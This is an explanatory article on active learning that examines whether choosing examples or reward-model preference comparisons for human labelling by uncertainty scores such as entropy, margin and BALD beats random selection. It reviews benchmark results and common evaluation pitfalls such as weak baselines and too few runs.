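# Why choosing model outputs for review by uncertainty often fails to beat choosing at random

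## How outputs are chosen for review, and why uncertainty should help

Active learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing which examples people should label when they cannot label them all. Unlabelled examples usually cost little to collect, but human labelling is expensive, so an active-learning method ranks the examples and sends only the highest-ranked ones to a reviewer. The most common method ranks examples by how uncertain the current model is about the answer. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) traces this method to Lewis and Gale (1994). The obvious alternative is random selection, which gives every example the same chance of review. Random selection needs no model or design, and it has done just as well in many experiments.

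The same choice comes up when developers train a language model on human judgements. Reviewers judge a small share of the outputs of this model, called the policy, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their judgements to score outputs that nobody has reviewed. Those scores are the training signal for the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system of this kind for simulated robots and Atari games, in which three processes run at the same time. The first runs the policy and uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm to adjust it towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. The second picks pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person, who marks the better clip. The third refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. Reviewers gave feedback on less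 than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. With language models, the reviewer compares two responses to the same prompt, and the verdict is called a preference comparison.

Reviewers see so little because their time is scarce. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who produced some 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week. Each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would occupy one full-time reviewer for more than four years. The policy, meanwhile, can generate new pairs of responses at almost no cost, so someone has to choose which few of them reviewers will label.

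### From preferences to probabilities

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. To learn that number from comparisons, developers need a rule linking scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a reviewer prefers response A to response B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 point for A gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2.2 points gives about 0.90. Only the difference counts: as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

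Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log P over the comparisons, where P is the probability the model gave to the reviewer's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.9, the penalty (−log P) is about 0.1 if the reviewer chose A and about 2.3 if the reviewer chose B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the reviewer answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one option is clearly better.

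Once trained, the reward model gives a probability for every comparison in the pool, including those no reviewer has seen. Selection by uncertainty is tempting because the ranking takes some computation but no labels.

### The selection loop

The standard procedure starts with a small random sample from the pool, the seed set, which reviewers label. A model trained on the seed set then gives every remaining item a selection score based on some measure of uncertainty (the literature calls the scoring rule an acquisition function). Reviewers label the top-scoring items, the developer adds them to the training set and retrains the model, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, followed this procedure in text classification with a seed set of 2.5% of the pool, and compared the results with those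 from random samples when 10% and 20% of the pool had been labelled.

The textbook version takes one item per round and retrains immediately, which is slow when the model is a large neural network, so most implementations take a batch. Some also avoid scoring the whole pool. Gleave and Irving, for example, drew 16 comparisons at random each time and kept the one with the highest score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the selection score can come from the policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a two-stage version, which filters first on the policy's uncertainty and then on the gap between the two responses' rewards, and finds that random selection is hard to beat.

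### The standard selection scores

Uncertainty sampling uses the predictions of a single model. There are three usual ways to turn a set of predicted probabilities into a score:

- Entropy is −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the possible labels y and measured in bits. It is highest when all labels are equally likely.
- Least confidence is 1 minus the probability of the most likely label.
- Margin is the gap between the most likely label and the runner-up, and the items with the smallest gap go to reviewers first.

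These scores can disagree when there are three or more labels. Take one item with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Margin ranks the first as more uncertain because its top two labels are tied, while entropy and least confidence rank the second as more uncertain because its probability is spread across all three labels. Settles notes that the three scores always produce the same ranking when there are only two labels, as in a preference comparison, because each ranks items by how close their probabilities are to 0.5.

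Query by committee uses several models instead of one, all trained on the same task but with different starting weights or different resamples of the data. Reviewers get the items on which the models disagree most. Disagreement can be measured by the entropy of the models' votes, called vote entropy, or by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far each model's probabilities are from the committee's average. Christiano and colleagues used a simpler measure, the variance of the models' predictions. They called it a crude approximation and reported that it hurt performance on some tasks.

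Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, gave disagreement a basis in information theory. Their score, Bayesian active learning by disagreement or BALD, is

BALD = (entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the members' predictions)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which member was right. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, or how much we should expect to learn from the label about which parameters are correct. Computing this directly would take an enormous amount of computation, because it means retraining on every possible answer to every candidate item and measuring how far the range of plausible parameters shrinks. Houlsby and colleagues' rearrangement needs only the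 current members' predictions, and they showed that it also applies to pairwise preferences. For a finite committee that reports probabilities, BALD equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the committee's mean, so the two approaches are then equivalent.

The three items below show what the subtraction does. On item 1, every member predicts 0.5. On item 2, half the members predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, so the average is also 0.5. On item 3, half predict 0.99 and half predict 0.6.

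| Item | Members' predictions | Average | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 3 | half 0.99, half 0.6 | 0.795 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Entropy ranks items 1 and 2 equally, and both above item 3. BALD ranks item 1 last because every committee member gives that item's two possible labels equal probability, so learning the label would not favour any member over the others. For item 2, either label would show that half the committee was badly wrong.

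### Two kinds of uncertainty

The members' agreement on item 1 reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the labels themselves. Their split on item 2 reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019) argue in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* that only epistemic uncertainty should guide selection, since more labels can reduce it. Their simplest model predicts an item's label from labelled items close to it. It predicts 0.5 both when an item has five positive and five negative neighbours, which is decent evidence for that prediction, and when it has no neighbours and 0.5 is only a default, so the probability alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Houlsby and colleagues made the same complaint about entropy as a selection score, which can keep selecting the noisiest items in the pool.

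Preference comparisons often involve both kinds of uncertainty. Two responses may be so close in quality that reviewers split evenly, and no number of additional labels would settle which is better. Or the responses may differ in a way that the reward model's training data does not yet cover.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives a precise formula for this under a common simplification, that the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. The information that one comparison carries about the weights is then p(1 − p) multiplied by the outer product of the feature difference with itself, where p is the predicted probability. The first factor supports uncertainty sampling. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so for the same feature difference, the comparison at p = 0.5 carries about 25 times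 as much information. But the second factor can make an uncertain comparison uninformative. Two almost identical responses have almost identical features, so the model gives them a probability near 0.5, and uncertainty sampling ranks the pair near the top even though comparing them gives almost no information about the weights.

BALD should avoid that problem, but *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticizes it for rewarding information about the model's parameters even when those parameters don't affect any prediction that matters. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) find incoherencies in the entropy-based measures and question whether total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part.

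The most damaging criticism comes from Young (2026), *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, which proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty (what more data removes) and its usual measure (mutual information) can contradict each other. Suppose a hidden fact decides the labels of one type of item, and every training item is of another type, whose labels are fair coin tosses. The measured epistemic uncertainty about the first type stays at one bit however many training items reviewers label, yet a single label of the first type would remove it. Whether more labels help therefore depends on what is in the pool. Young also proves, for two idealised training regimes, that disagreement within an ensemble (a set of models, or of output heads on one model) depends on the training procedure and not on the epistemic uncertainty it is meant to estimate. The distinction can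 still be useful for selection, but a high BALD score from a real ensemble is weaker evidence of epistemic uncertainty than the formula suggests.

### The best case for choosing

The standard demonstration of what selection can achieve is a toy problem. The items are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Reviewers, who never make mistakes, label an item positive if it lies above an unknown threshold and negative otherwise. The task is to find the threshold to within an error e.

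Suppose the labels so far put the threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7. The labels of items outside that gap are already known, so labelling them adds no information. The best item to label is the one in the middle, at 0.45, because either answer halves the gap. Repeating this step is a binary search, which reaches an error of e in about log₂(1/e) labels, or about 10 for an error of 0.001. A random item is useful only if it lands in the gap. Once the gap has shrunk to 0.01, 99 random labels in 100 add no information, and reaching the same error of 0.001 takes a number of labels of order 1/e, or about 1,000.

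Uncertainty-based selection can produce the efficient strategy, binary search, without anyone programming it in. If the thresholds of a committee's members are spaced evenly across the gap, the members split in half at the midpoint. BALD reaches one bit there, the most information a two-way label can carry.

Some results extend this advantage beyond a line. Settles reports a 1997 analysis by Freund and colleagues, which found that, under certain assumptions, query by committee needs on the order of d log(1/e) labels, compared with d/e for examples chosen at random. Here d measures the complexity of the class of models. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2011) proves that, for a broad family of noise-free classification problems, any method of learning from randomly chosen examples has an active counterpart that eventually needs fewer labels. But this result concerns very large numbers of labels,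 so it offers little assurance to someone with a budget of a few thousand, and the active method in the proof need not be uncertainty sampling. Hanneke also cites earlier findings that, for many problems, active learning gains nothing in the worst case.

Noise removes much of the remaining savings. In the lecture slides *Active learning*, Tosh cites a lower bound for problems in which the best available model has an error rate v. For some distributions of data, any active learner needs on the order of d(v/e)² labels to come within e of that rate. With v at 0.25 and e at 0.01, the factor multiplying d is 625, compared with about 7 for the logarithm in the noise-free case. Tosh adds that these distributions are not very natural, so the bound shows only what can go wrong. Still, reward models learn from people who disagree with one another, so it would be rash to expect savings as large as those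 in the threshold problem.

### The argument in seven premises

The case for reviewing the most uncertain outputs depends on reward models resembling the threshold problem closely enough to keep some of its savings. This requires seven conditions, all of which hold in the threshold problem. One is that random selection is not already about as good as any method can be. If it is, choosing by uncertainty only ties with it. If any of the other six conditions fails, choosing by uncertainty can do worse than random, because the budget goes on unhelpful items while a random sample would at least have represented the pool.

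1. The current model can already judge its own uncertainty. On the line, two labels are enough to mark out exactly what remains unknown. A reward model fitted to a small seed set has to rank thousands of comparisons on the strength of very little, and its early rankings shape the data behind all the later ones.

2. Uncertain items can be learned. The model must be capable of fitting the labels it receives and of applying them elsewhere. Settles gives the example of an isolated item that sits right on the boundary between two classes. It is as uncertain as an item can be, but it resembles nothing else in the pool, so its label hardly improves the model.

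3. Their labels are reliable. A comparison looks uncertain when the two responses have similar scores, and reviewers may well find those same pairs hard to separate. Selection would then concentrate the budget where human judgement is shakiest.

4. The top items teach different things. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that BALD was meant for labelling one item and retraining immediately, whereas in practice people usually take the top items as a batch. Near-duplicates get nearly equal scores. If one of them ranks first, its copies are probably close behind, and reviewers end up answering the same question several times.

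5. The score measures ignorance. It should be high because the model lacks data, and not because labels are noisy or because the members of an ensemble happened to start from different weights.

6. The labels serve the model finally trained. Lowell and colleagues point out that labelled datasets tend to outlast the models that helped to select them. An item that was informative for one model may be of little use to its successor. The policy changes during training as well, so the reward model will have to score outputs unlike those in the original pool.

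7. Random selection leaves room for improvement. On the line it wastes nearly every label once the gap is small. If the items in a pool are all about equally informative, or a random sample of the same size already brings the model close to its ceiling, then even a perfect selection score has almost nothing to gain.

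## What comparisons with random selection have found

Uncertainty-based selection has had several dependable successes against random selection, so the claim that it never helps is false. There is much stronger evidence that it sometimes helps but nobody can tell beforehand when. A third claim, often confused with these two, is that the gains are real but too small to be worth the trouble. That depends on what a label costs, so accuracy figures alone are not enough to judge it.

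Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Researchers take a dataset with known labels, hide the labels, and reveal only those of the items a method selects. They train one model on these items and another of the same kind on an equal number of randomly chosen items, then compare the two on separate test data. None of the experiments in this section used preference comparisons, which a separate, smaller set of experiments has tested.

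### One model, several scores

Lowell and colleagues ran their text-classification tests on four datasets: sentences from film reviews, customer product reviews, subjective and objective statements, and TREC, a collection of questions sorted into six topics. They trained three kinds of model. One was a support vector machine (SVM), here a simple classifier that works from word counts. The other two were neural networks, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word. In the standard setting, the same model selects the items and learns from them.

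Each model used entropy and query by committee to select items, with ten members on each committee. The two neural networks also used a version of BALD, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off and counts how often the runs disagree. Every result is an average over ten runs, each with its own seed set.

Choosing by uncertainty beat random selection in 39 of 64 comparisons, or 60.9%. Entropy did so in 17 of 24, query by committee in 12 of 24 and BALD in 10 of 16. Much of this lead comes from one dataset, the subjective and objective statements, where choosing by uncertainty won all 16 comparisons. On the other three datasets it won 23 of 48, slightly under half.

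Results for the same CNN on TREC varied widely with the score and the number of labels. With 20% of the pool labelled, BALD raised accuracy from the 76.1% achieved by random selection to 79.8%, the largest gain in the text-classification results. The largest loss came with 10% labelled, when query by committee reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 62.8%.

Lowell and colleagues also report that in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, at least one score beat random selection. That sounds better than it is, because it gives selection the best of two or three attempts and a developer gets only one. Two fair coins will show at least one head 75% of the time. (The scores' results are not independent, so the comparison is rough.)

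The results were quite different on their other task, named-entity recognition, which means finding the words in a text that name people, places, organisations and so on. Across two collections of text and two models, selection beat random choice in all 16 same-model comparisons, by between 0.3 and 1.7 points of F1, a measure that penalises both missed names and false ones. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that selection never helps. A plausible reason for the gains is that most words in ordinary text name nothing, so a model can learn little from many random sentences.

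### Leaving selection switched on

Some labelling tools let a developer make selection a permanent part of the workflow, which would be sensible if selection sometimes helped and never hurt. Ghose and Nguyen (2024) tested this in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*. They combined five datasets, seven classifiers, two batch sizes and five ways of choosing items, one of them random, and ran each of the 350 configurations three times, for 1,050 trials. Each trial started from a pool of 20,000 texts and continued until 5,000 had labels. At every stage, they compared the model's F1 with that of a model trained on the same number of random items.

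The four selection methods did worse than random selection 51.82% of the time, and the mean change in F1 was −0.74%. These figures cover selection methods in general, and only one of the four, margin sampling, is plain uncertainty sampling. Discriminative active learning, for instance, picks the items that look least like those already labelled. Margin sampling did better than the four methods did overall.

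| | Share of the time below random | Mean change when not below random | Mean change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods and classifiers | 51.82% | +0.89% | −0.74% |
| Margin sampling | 38.45% | +0.97% | −0.25% |
| Discriminative active learning | 70.12% | +0.82% | −1.29% |
| Linear SVM on averaged word vectors | 61.71% | +0.70% | −1.90% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 7.71% | +1.29% | +1.01% |

Margin sampling matched or beat random selection more than 60% of the time but did worse on average, because its losses were larger than its gains. From these figures, its average loss when it fell behind works out to about 2.2%, more than twice its typical gain. The losses were concentrated in the early stages, when few items had labels, so a developer who stops early faces most of the risk. By 5,000 labels all the methods, including random selection, performed nearly the same, so there is little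 to gain from margin sampling by continuing.

RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, is the exception. Ghose and Nguyen adjusted all its weights to the new labels in every round, while the other six classifiers worked from a fixed numerical representation of the text. With RoBERTa, selection did worse than random only 7.71% of the time, and the mean gain was about 1%. Ghose and Nguyen suggest that a model trained as a single piece represents the data more coherently, but they cannot rule out that RoBERTa's particular pretraining is responsible. They also estimated how much each choice contributed to the results, and gave the classifier an importance of 0.63 and the selection method 0.42. Papers on active learning usually concentrate on proposing new selection methods, although the selection method had the smaller estimated importance here.

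A developer cannot easily check whether selection is helping. Measuring its advantage requires labeling a random sample of about the same size, and a developer who could do that would have had little need to select. A small early trial is not much use either, because early success may not last, as Lowell and colleagues found. Minor decisions can also change the outcome. When Lowell and colleagues first tried to match the results of an earlier study with a similar design, they got very different results, and much of the difference came from using another set of pretrained word vectors.

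Ghose and Nguyen therefore treat every dataset, classifier and method as equally likely. The expected result is then a plain average, and using a selection method instead of choosing at random lowers it by 0.74%. This assumption is too pessimistic, because developers can read the literature and would presumably choose margin sampling and a fine-tuned model. But they cannot choose their dataset, so its effect is still left to chance.

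### Where plain uncertainty sampling wins

Some of the best results for uncertainty sampling come from logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. It uses the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry model, so it is fairly closely related to a simple reward model. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (Yang and Loog, 2016) compared nine selection methods with random selection on 44 two-class datasets. Each experiment started with one labelled example of each class, added one item at a time, and was repeated 20 times. The paper measured performance by the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the model's average accuracy over the whole labelling process.

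Entropy sampling, the simplest of the nine methods, had the best average, 0.810 against 0.796 for random selection. It won on 33 of the 44 datasets, tied on 7 and lost on 4. One of the datasets was a collection of 80 image-classification tasks drawn from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On those tasks, entropy sampling won 58 times and lost 15, but its average of 0.783 was only slightly above random selection's 0.778. All eight more elaborate methods averaged below random selection.

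Entropy sampling did better against random selection on easy datasets than on hard ones. On the ten easiest, where random selection scored above 0.90, entropy sampling always scored higher, by 0.007 to 0.040. On the 17 hardest, where random selection scored below 0.75, entropy sampling scored lower on five. These included blood, the only dataset on which random selection beat all nine methods. Logistic regression may struggle with a dataset because the labels are noisy or because no weighted sum of the features can separate the classes. Either problem can fill the uncertain region with items that do little to improve the model. The easy datasets are closer to the threshold problem, with a clear boundary and reliable labels on both sides.

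However, Yang and Loog found that each of the nine methods was significantly worse than random selection on at least one real dataset, even after they averaged results over repeated runs.

### Margin sampling on larger benchmarks

*Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison so far. It covers 28 implementations of selection methods, including random selection, on 92 datasets of tabular data (rows of measurements or categories), with three kinds of model and six batch sizes. The full grid had more than 4.6 million combinations. In the overall ranking, only margin-based methods beat random selection. Entropy, least confidence and one form of query by committee came close behind. On most datasets, the methods differed by less than 1%.

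That ranking deserves some caution because some of the lowest places reflect faulty or slow software. Gonsior and colleagues gave a score of zero to runs that crashed or took more than five minutes per round. Results also varied between implementations of the same method. Two implementations of QUIRE had a correlation of only 44.5%, and different methods in the same software package often behaved more alike than the same method in different packages. This may partly explain why earlier benchmarks disagree. Gonsior and colleagues cite three that favour uncertainty-based methods, each recommending a different one, and others in which methods not based on uncertainty performed better.

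Tabular data could be a special case, but *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (Werner, Burchert and colleagues, 2024) also covers images and text. It repeated every experiment 50 times and ranked 13 ways of choosing items, with 1 as the best rank. Margin sampling had a mean rank of 4.8 and random selection 9.2. Margin sampling also ranked above random selection on all seven datasets, while entropy, least confidence and BALD each failed to do so on at least one. BALD came first among the usable methods on one tabular dataset and last of all on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. On images generally, least confidence did better than margin sampling.

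Werner and colleagues chose the benchmark's three tabular datasets partly because most selection methods beat random selection on them, so success there was close to guaranteed. They did not apply this criterion to the image and text datasets, so margin sampling's lead on those is better evidence.

The same benchmark also provides evidence for premise 7, that random selection leaves room for improvement. Its thirteenth method was an oracle that a developer could never run in practice. In each round, it tries 20 random candidates with their true labels and keeps the one that raises accuracy on the test data most. It beat the best real method by 5% on average. Part of that lead comes from fitting the test data, but the pools evidently contained better items than those selected by any of the scores, so a lack of room for improvement is unlikely to explain most of the failures on these datasets.

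More recently, *probly* (2026) found similar results on tabular data. No method beat margin sampling with an ordinary model, and most methods designed to represent uncertainty better did not even beat random selection. Scores based on total uncertainty also did better than those based on epistemic uncertainty alone, which counts against the view that only epistemic uncertainty should guide selection. The paper's explanation is that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes, where labels are useful anyway.

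In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), random selection was still behind most other methods at the end on one tabular dataset, but all the methods performed similarly in some of the image experiments. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) tested selection beyond classification, on six tabular datasets where the model predicts a number. Uncertainty-based selection beat random selection in most settings, using a softer rule than usual that drew items at random but gave the more uncertain ones higher probabilities.

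Margin sampling has beaten random selection more consistently than any other uncertainty score. Its advantage over entropy probably comes from tasks with many classes, where entropy can be high because the model spreads some probability over a dozen unlikely labels. Margin sampling ignores those labels and compares only the top two, and the choice between them usually decides the prediction. This advantage disappears when there are only two labels, as in a preference comparison. Yang and Loog's two-class results are a better guide to that case, and they show a small average gain over random selection, with some losses on hard datasets.

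### What a gain is worth

A gain of one percentage point can correspond to a large saving in labels, because accuracy rises slowly once a model has seen a few hundred examples. Lowell and colleagues selected from a pool of 8,000 subjective and objective statements. The CNN reached 86.3% accuracy with 800 labels chosen by entropy. With random selection, it reached 85.3% at 800 labels and 87.9% at 1,600. Linear interpolation between those two results suggests that random selection would need about 1,100 labels to reach 86.3%, so choosing by entropy saved roughly 300 labels, or more than a quarter. The true saving is probably somewhat smaller, since learning curves tend to flatten as labels accumulate. The same calculation for their best result in named-entity recognition gives a saving of almost a third.

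That may be too little to pay for the extra work when labels are cheap and the model is large, but enough when labeling requires expensive experts and the model is small. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison estimated for Skywork-Reward-V2, 300 labels would cost between $30 and $210, which would not cover much of an engineer's time. If each label took five minutes, they would take 25 hours. Computing the scores can take very little time. In Yang and Loog's timing tests on a laptop, entropy sampling took an average of 0.19 seconds to choose 40 items. A large language model requires more computation because it has to process the whole pool again in every round.

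Any such estimate must also account for cases where selecting by uncertainty wastes labels. On the customer reviews, the LSTM reached 66.3% with about 600 labels chosen by entropy, but it had already reached 66.1% with about 300 chosen at random.

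## How comparisons with random selection go wrong

Gains over random selection often shrink when someone repeats the experiment. Gonsior and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues re-ran a large 2021 benchmark and found that more than half of the selection methods had no significant advantage over random selection. Yet of the methods that Werner and colleagues considered for their benchmark, all but BALD came from papers that claimed a new best result.

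Those claims may all accurately describe the experiments behind them. But an experiment compares two trained models, and their scores can differ for reasons other than which examples were labeled. Most of the common faults make selection look better than it is, though some make it look worse.

### A badly trained baseline

A large neural network can memorise a few thousand labelled images and still do badly on new ones. Developers use regularisation techniques to make memorising harder. One of these, data augmentation, trains the model on altered copies of each image, such as flipped, cropped or recoloured ones. Several well-known papers on selection used almost no augmentation. This matters because better training does not raise the scores of uncertainty-based and random selection equally.

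Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019), in *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a companion set with 100 classes instead of ten. They started with labels for 5,000 randomly chosen images and added 2,500 per round until they had 20,000. Without augmentation, every selection method clearly beat random selection on CIFAR-10. The best method, which trains an extra module to predict the model's error on each item, beat it by 3.2 points. With modern augmentation, all scores rose sharply and the selection methods performed within 0.4 points of one another. On CIFAR-100, the best lead without augmentation was 1.4 points. With augmentation, the ranking changed and some methods fell below random selection.

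Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, added regularisation by randomly transforming the images and by averaging the model's weights over several snapshots taken during training. None of the selection methods they tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 then did better than random selection. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, could also decide whether a method beat random selection. In one test with 10,000 labels, VAAL, a method that picks items that look unlike those already labelled, led random selection by 1.6 points with one optimiser and trailed it by 0.5 with another. The second optimiser raised random selection's own score by six points.

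Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, show how much better the older random baselines could have been. They tuned only the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the data augmentation, and they did this once, before any selection. Their random baseline then scored higher on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than several papers had originally reported for their own selection methods.

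The table below gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for random selection alone. The first row is the baseline from the 2019 paper that introduced VAAL, the next two come from Munjal and colleagues, and the last comes from Lüth and colleagues. VGG16 and ResNet-18 are image-recognition networks.

| Training | 5,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 baseline, VGG16 | 61.4% | 68.2% | 76.0% |
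| Ordinary, VGG16 | 69.5% | 77.3% | 82.6% |
| Regularised, VGG16 | 79.9% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| Tuned, ResNet-18 | 85.5% | 90.5% | not tested |

With 5,000 labels, the results differ by 24 points, and none of that difference comes from selection. Part of the last row's lead comes from its newer network, but the first three rows all use the same network. Regularised training with 10,000 labels also beat ordinary training with 20,000. Lüth and colleagues report an even larger reduction when labels are few. Their model reached 44% accuracy with about 200 labels, while an earlier study had needed 1,000. In the best text results of Lowell and colleagues, choosing by uncertainty reduced the labels needed by only a quarter to a third, so a developer with an untuned model should probably tune it before trying to select by uncertainty.

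A lead over a weak baseline is poor evidence that a selection method works. The method could still be useful, because it might keep its lead under better training.

### Too few runs

Training a neural network involves many random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the data. An active-learning experiment adds the choice of which examples to label first. Researchers therefore repeat each experiment with different random seeds, the numbers that fix these choices (unrelated to the seed set). But each repetition requires retraining the model in every round, so many papers report only three or five runs.

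Munjal and colleagues trained 25 models for each method, from five starting sets with five initialisations each. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1 to 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 labels, random selection came first among eight methods on one starting set, but an entropy-based method beat it by 1.65 points on another, even though each result was an average of five runs. Over all 25 runs, no method differed significantly from random selection. On ImageNet, where they could run each method only twice, VAAL beat random selection by 1.3 points in the first run with 15% of the data labelled and trailed it by 0.7 in the second.

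Werner and colleagues ran margin sampling 100 times on one tabular dataset, then drew smaller groups of runs as if each group were a published study. Margin sampling beat random selection on average over all 100 runs, but some groups of three or five runs showed it doing worse. Groups of 50 all came close to the true average.

The number of runs needed follows from a standard calculation. Suppose selection really adds one point of accuracy, and each method's score has a standard deviation of one point from run to run. With n runs of each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) points. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The gain then has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the false-alarm rate plus 0.84 for the detection rate. This gives

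n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gain)² ≈ 15.7

or 16 runs of each method. A small correction, for having to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs, makes it 17.

With three runs of each, the test would detect the gain only about one time in six, and the better method would have the lower average about one time in nine. The problem grows with the number of methods compared. If seven selection methods were all as good as random selection, the best of the seven would still appear to lead it by about 0.8 points on average over three runs. This alone could produce many of the new best results in the literature.

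The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is two points instead of one, detecting the same gain takes about 64 runs of each method. Researchers need fewer runs if they give both methods the same starting labels and test data in each pair of runs, since a lucky starting set then helps both. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, ten pairs are enough to detect that gain when the standard deviation is one point.

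The same arithmetic limits what a negative result can prove. With 25 runs and the variation they observed, Munjal and colleagues could reliably detect a gain only if it was at least roughly 0.8 to 2 points, and that minimum rose once they corrected for testing several methods. They could easily have missed a real gain of one point.

Studies use few runs mainly because each run requires training many models. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, calculate that a modest study with five selection methods, ten rounds, five datasets and five runs requires 1,250 trained models. With 17 runs it would require 4,250. Still, *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) treats repeated random baselines as the minimum standard. Scores also vary between runs outside active learning. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), the scores of current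 language-model agents varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs.

### Tuning on labels that a user would not have

Developers normally try several training settings, check each on a labelled validation set and keep the best. Choosing a selection method this way could cancel any saving in labelling, because each method selects different items to label. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. In practice, a developer has to pick a method in advance, based on other people's experiments.

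Researchers working with fully labelled datasets can adjust a new method until it works and then report only the labels it would have used. Lüth and colleagues found papers whose methods had sensitive settings of their own, but in which the researchers did not explain how they had chosen them. If researchers tune the new method but run the random baseline on default settings, part of the reported gain comes from tuning.

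Even careful benchmarks use validation sets that may be unrealistic in practice. Lüth and colleagues used validation sets five times the size of the starting set, so a model that began with 50 labelled images had another 250 for tuning. They concede that this may be more than a user would want to set aside. Werner and colleagues drew their validation data from the whole dataset, which they acknowledge nobody could do in practice. The random baseline had the same advantage in both cases, so the comparison is less affected than the absolute scores. A smaller validation set may also be enough, since Munjal and colleagues saw no clear effect on accuracy when they cut theirs from 10% of the data to 2%.

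### One dataset, one budget

Lüth and colleagues list five pitfalls in evaluating selection methods. Two are leaving the model untuned and not comparing with other ways of using unlabelled data. The other three are testing too few kinds of data, too few sizes of starting set and too few batch sizes. None of the earlier studies they checked avoided all five.

Their own experiments covered five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 LT (a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal classes), and two naturally unbalanced collections, MIO-TCD (vehicles) and ISIC-2019 (skin lesions). The starting set and each later batch contained five labels per class in the small-budget setting and 100 per class (50 for CIFAR-100) in the large-budget setting. The table shows the difference from random selection, in points of accuracy averaged over the labelling process, for models trained from scratch. For MIO-TCD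 and ISIC-2019, the measure gives every class equal weight.

| Dataset | Entropy, small budget | Entropy, large budget | BALD, small budget | BALD, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −4.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | −5.6 | +1.0 | −0.1 | +1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 LT | +1.3 | +1.9 | +3.0 | +3.3 |
| MIO-TCD | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.6 | +8.2 |
| ISIC-2019 | −1.4 | +3.6 | −1.9 | +2.6 |

Entropy did worse than random selection on four of the five datasets with the small budget and better on four of the five with the large one. A paper that reported only large budgets could present the same method as a success. Each figure is based on three runs, so the smaller differences mean little, but BALD's 8.2-point lead on MIO-TCD is much larger than the noise. Even this lead became a 9.3-point deficit when Lüth and colleagues first trained the network on the unlabelled images.

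They recommend BADGE, which selects items that are both uncertain and different from one another, and report that it never did worse than random selection. This conclusion is based on significance tests with three runs per setting. On ISIC-2019 with the small budget, BADGE averaged 1.7 points below random selection, but the random runs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so three runs are too few to tell which was better.

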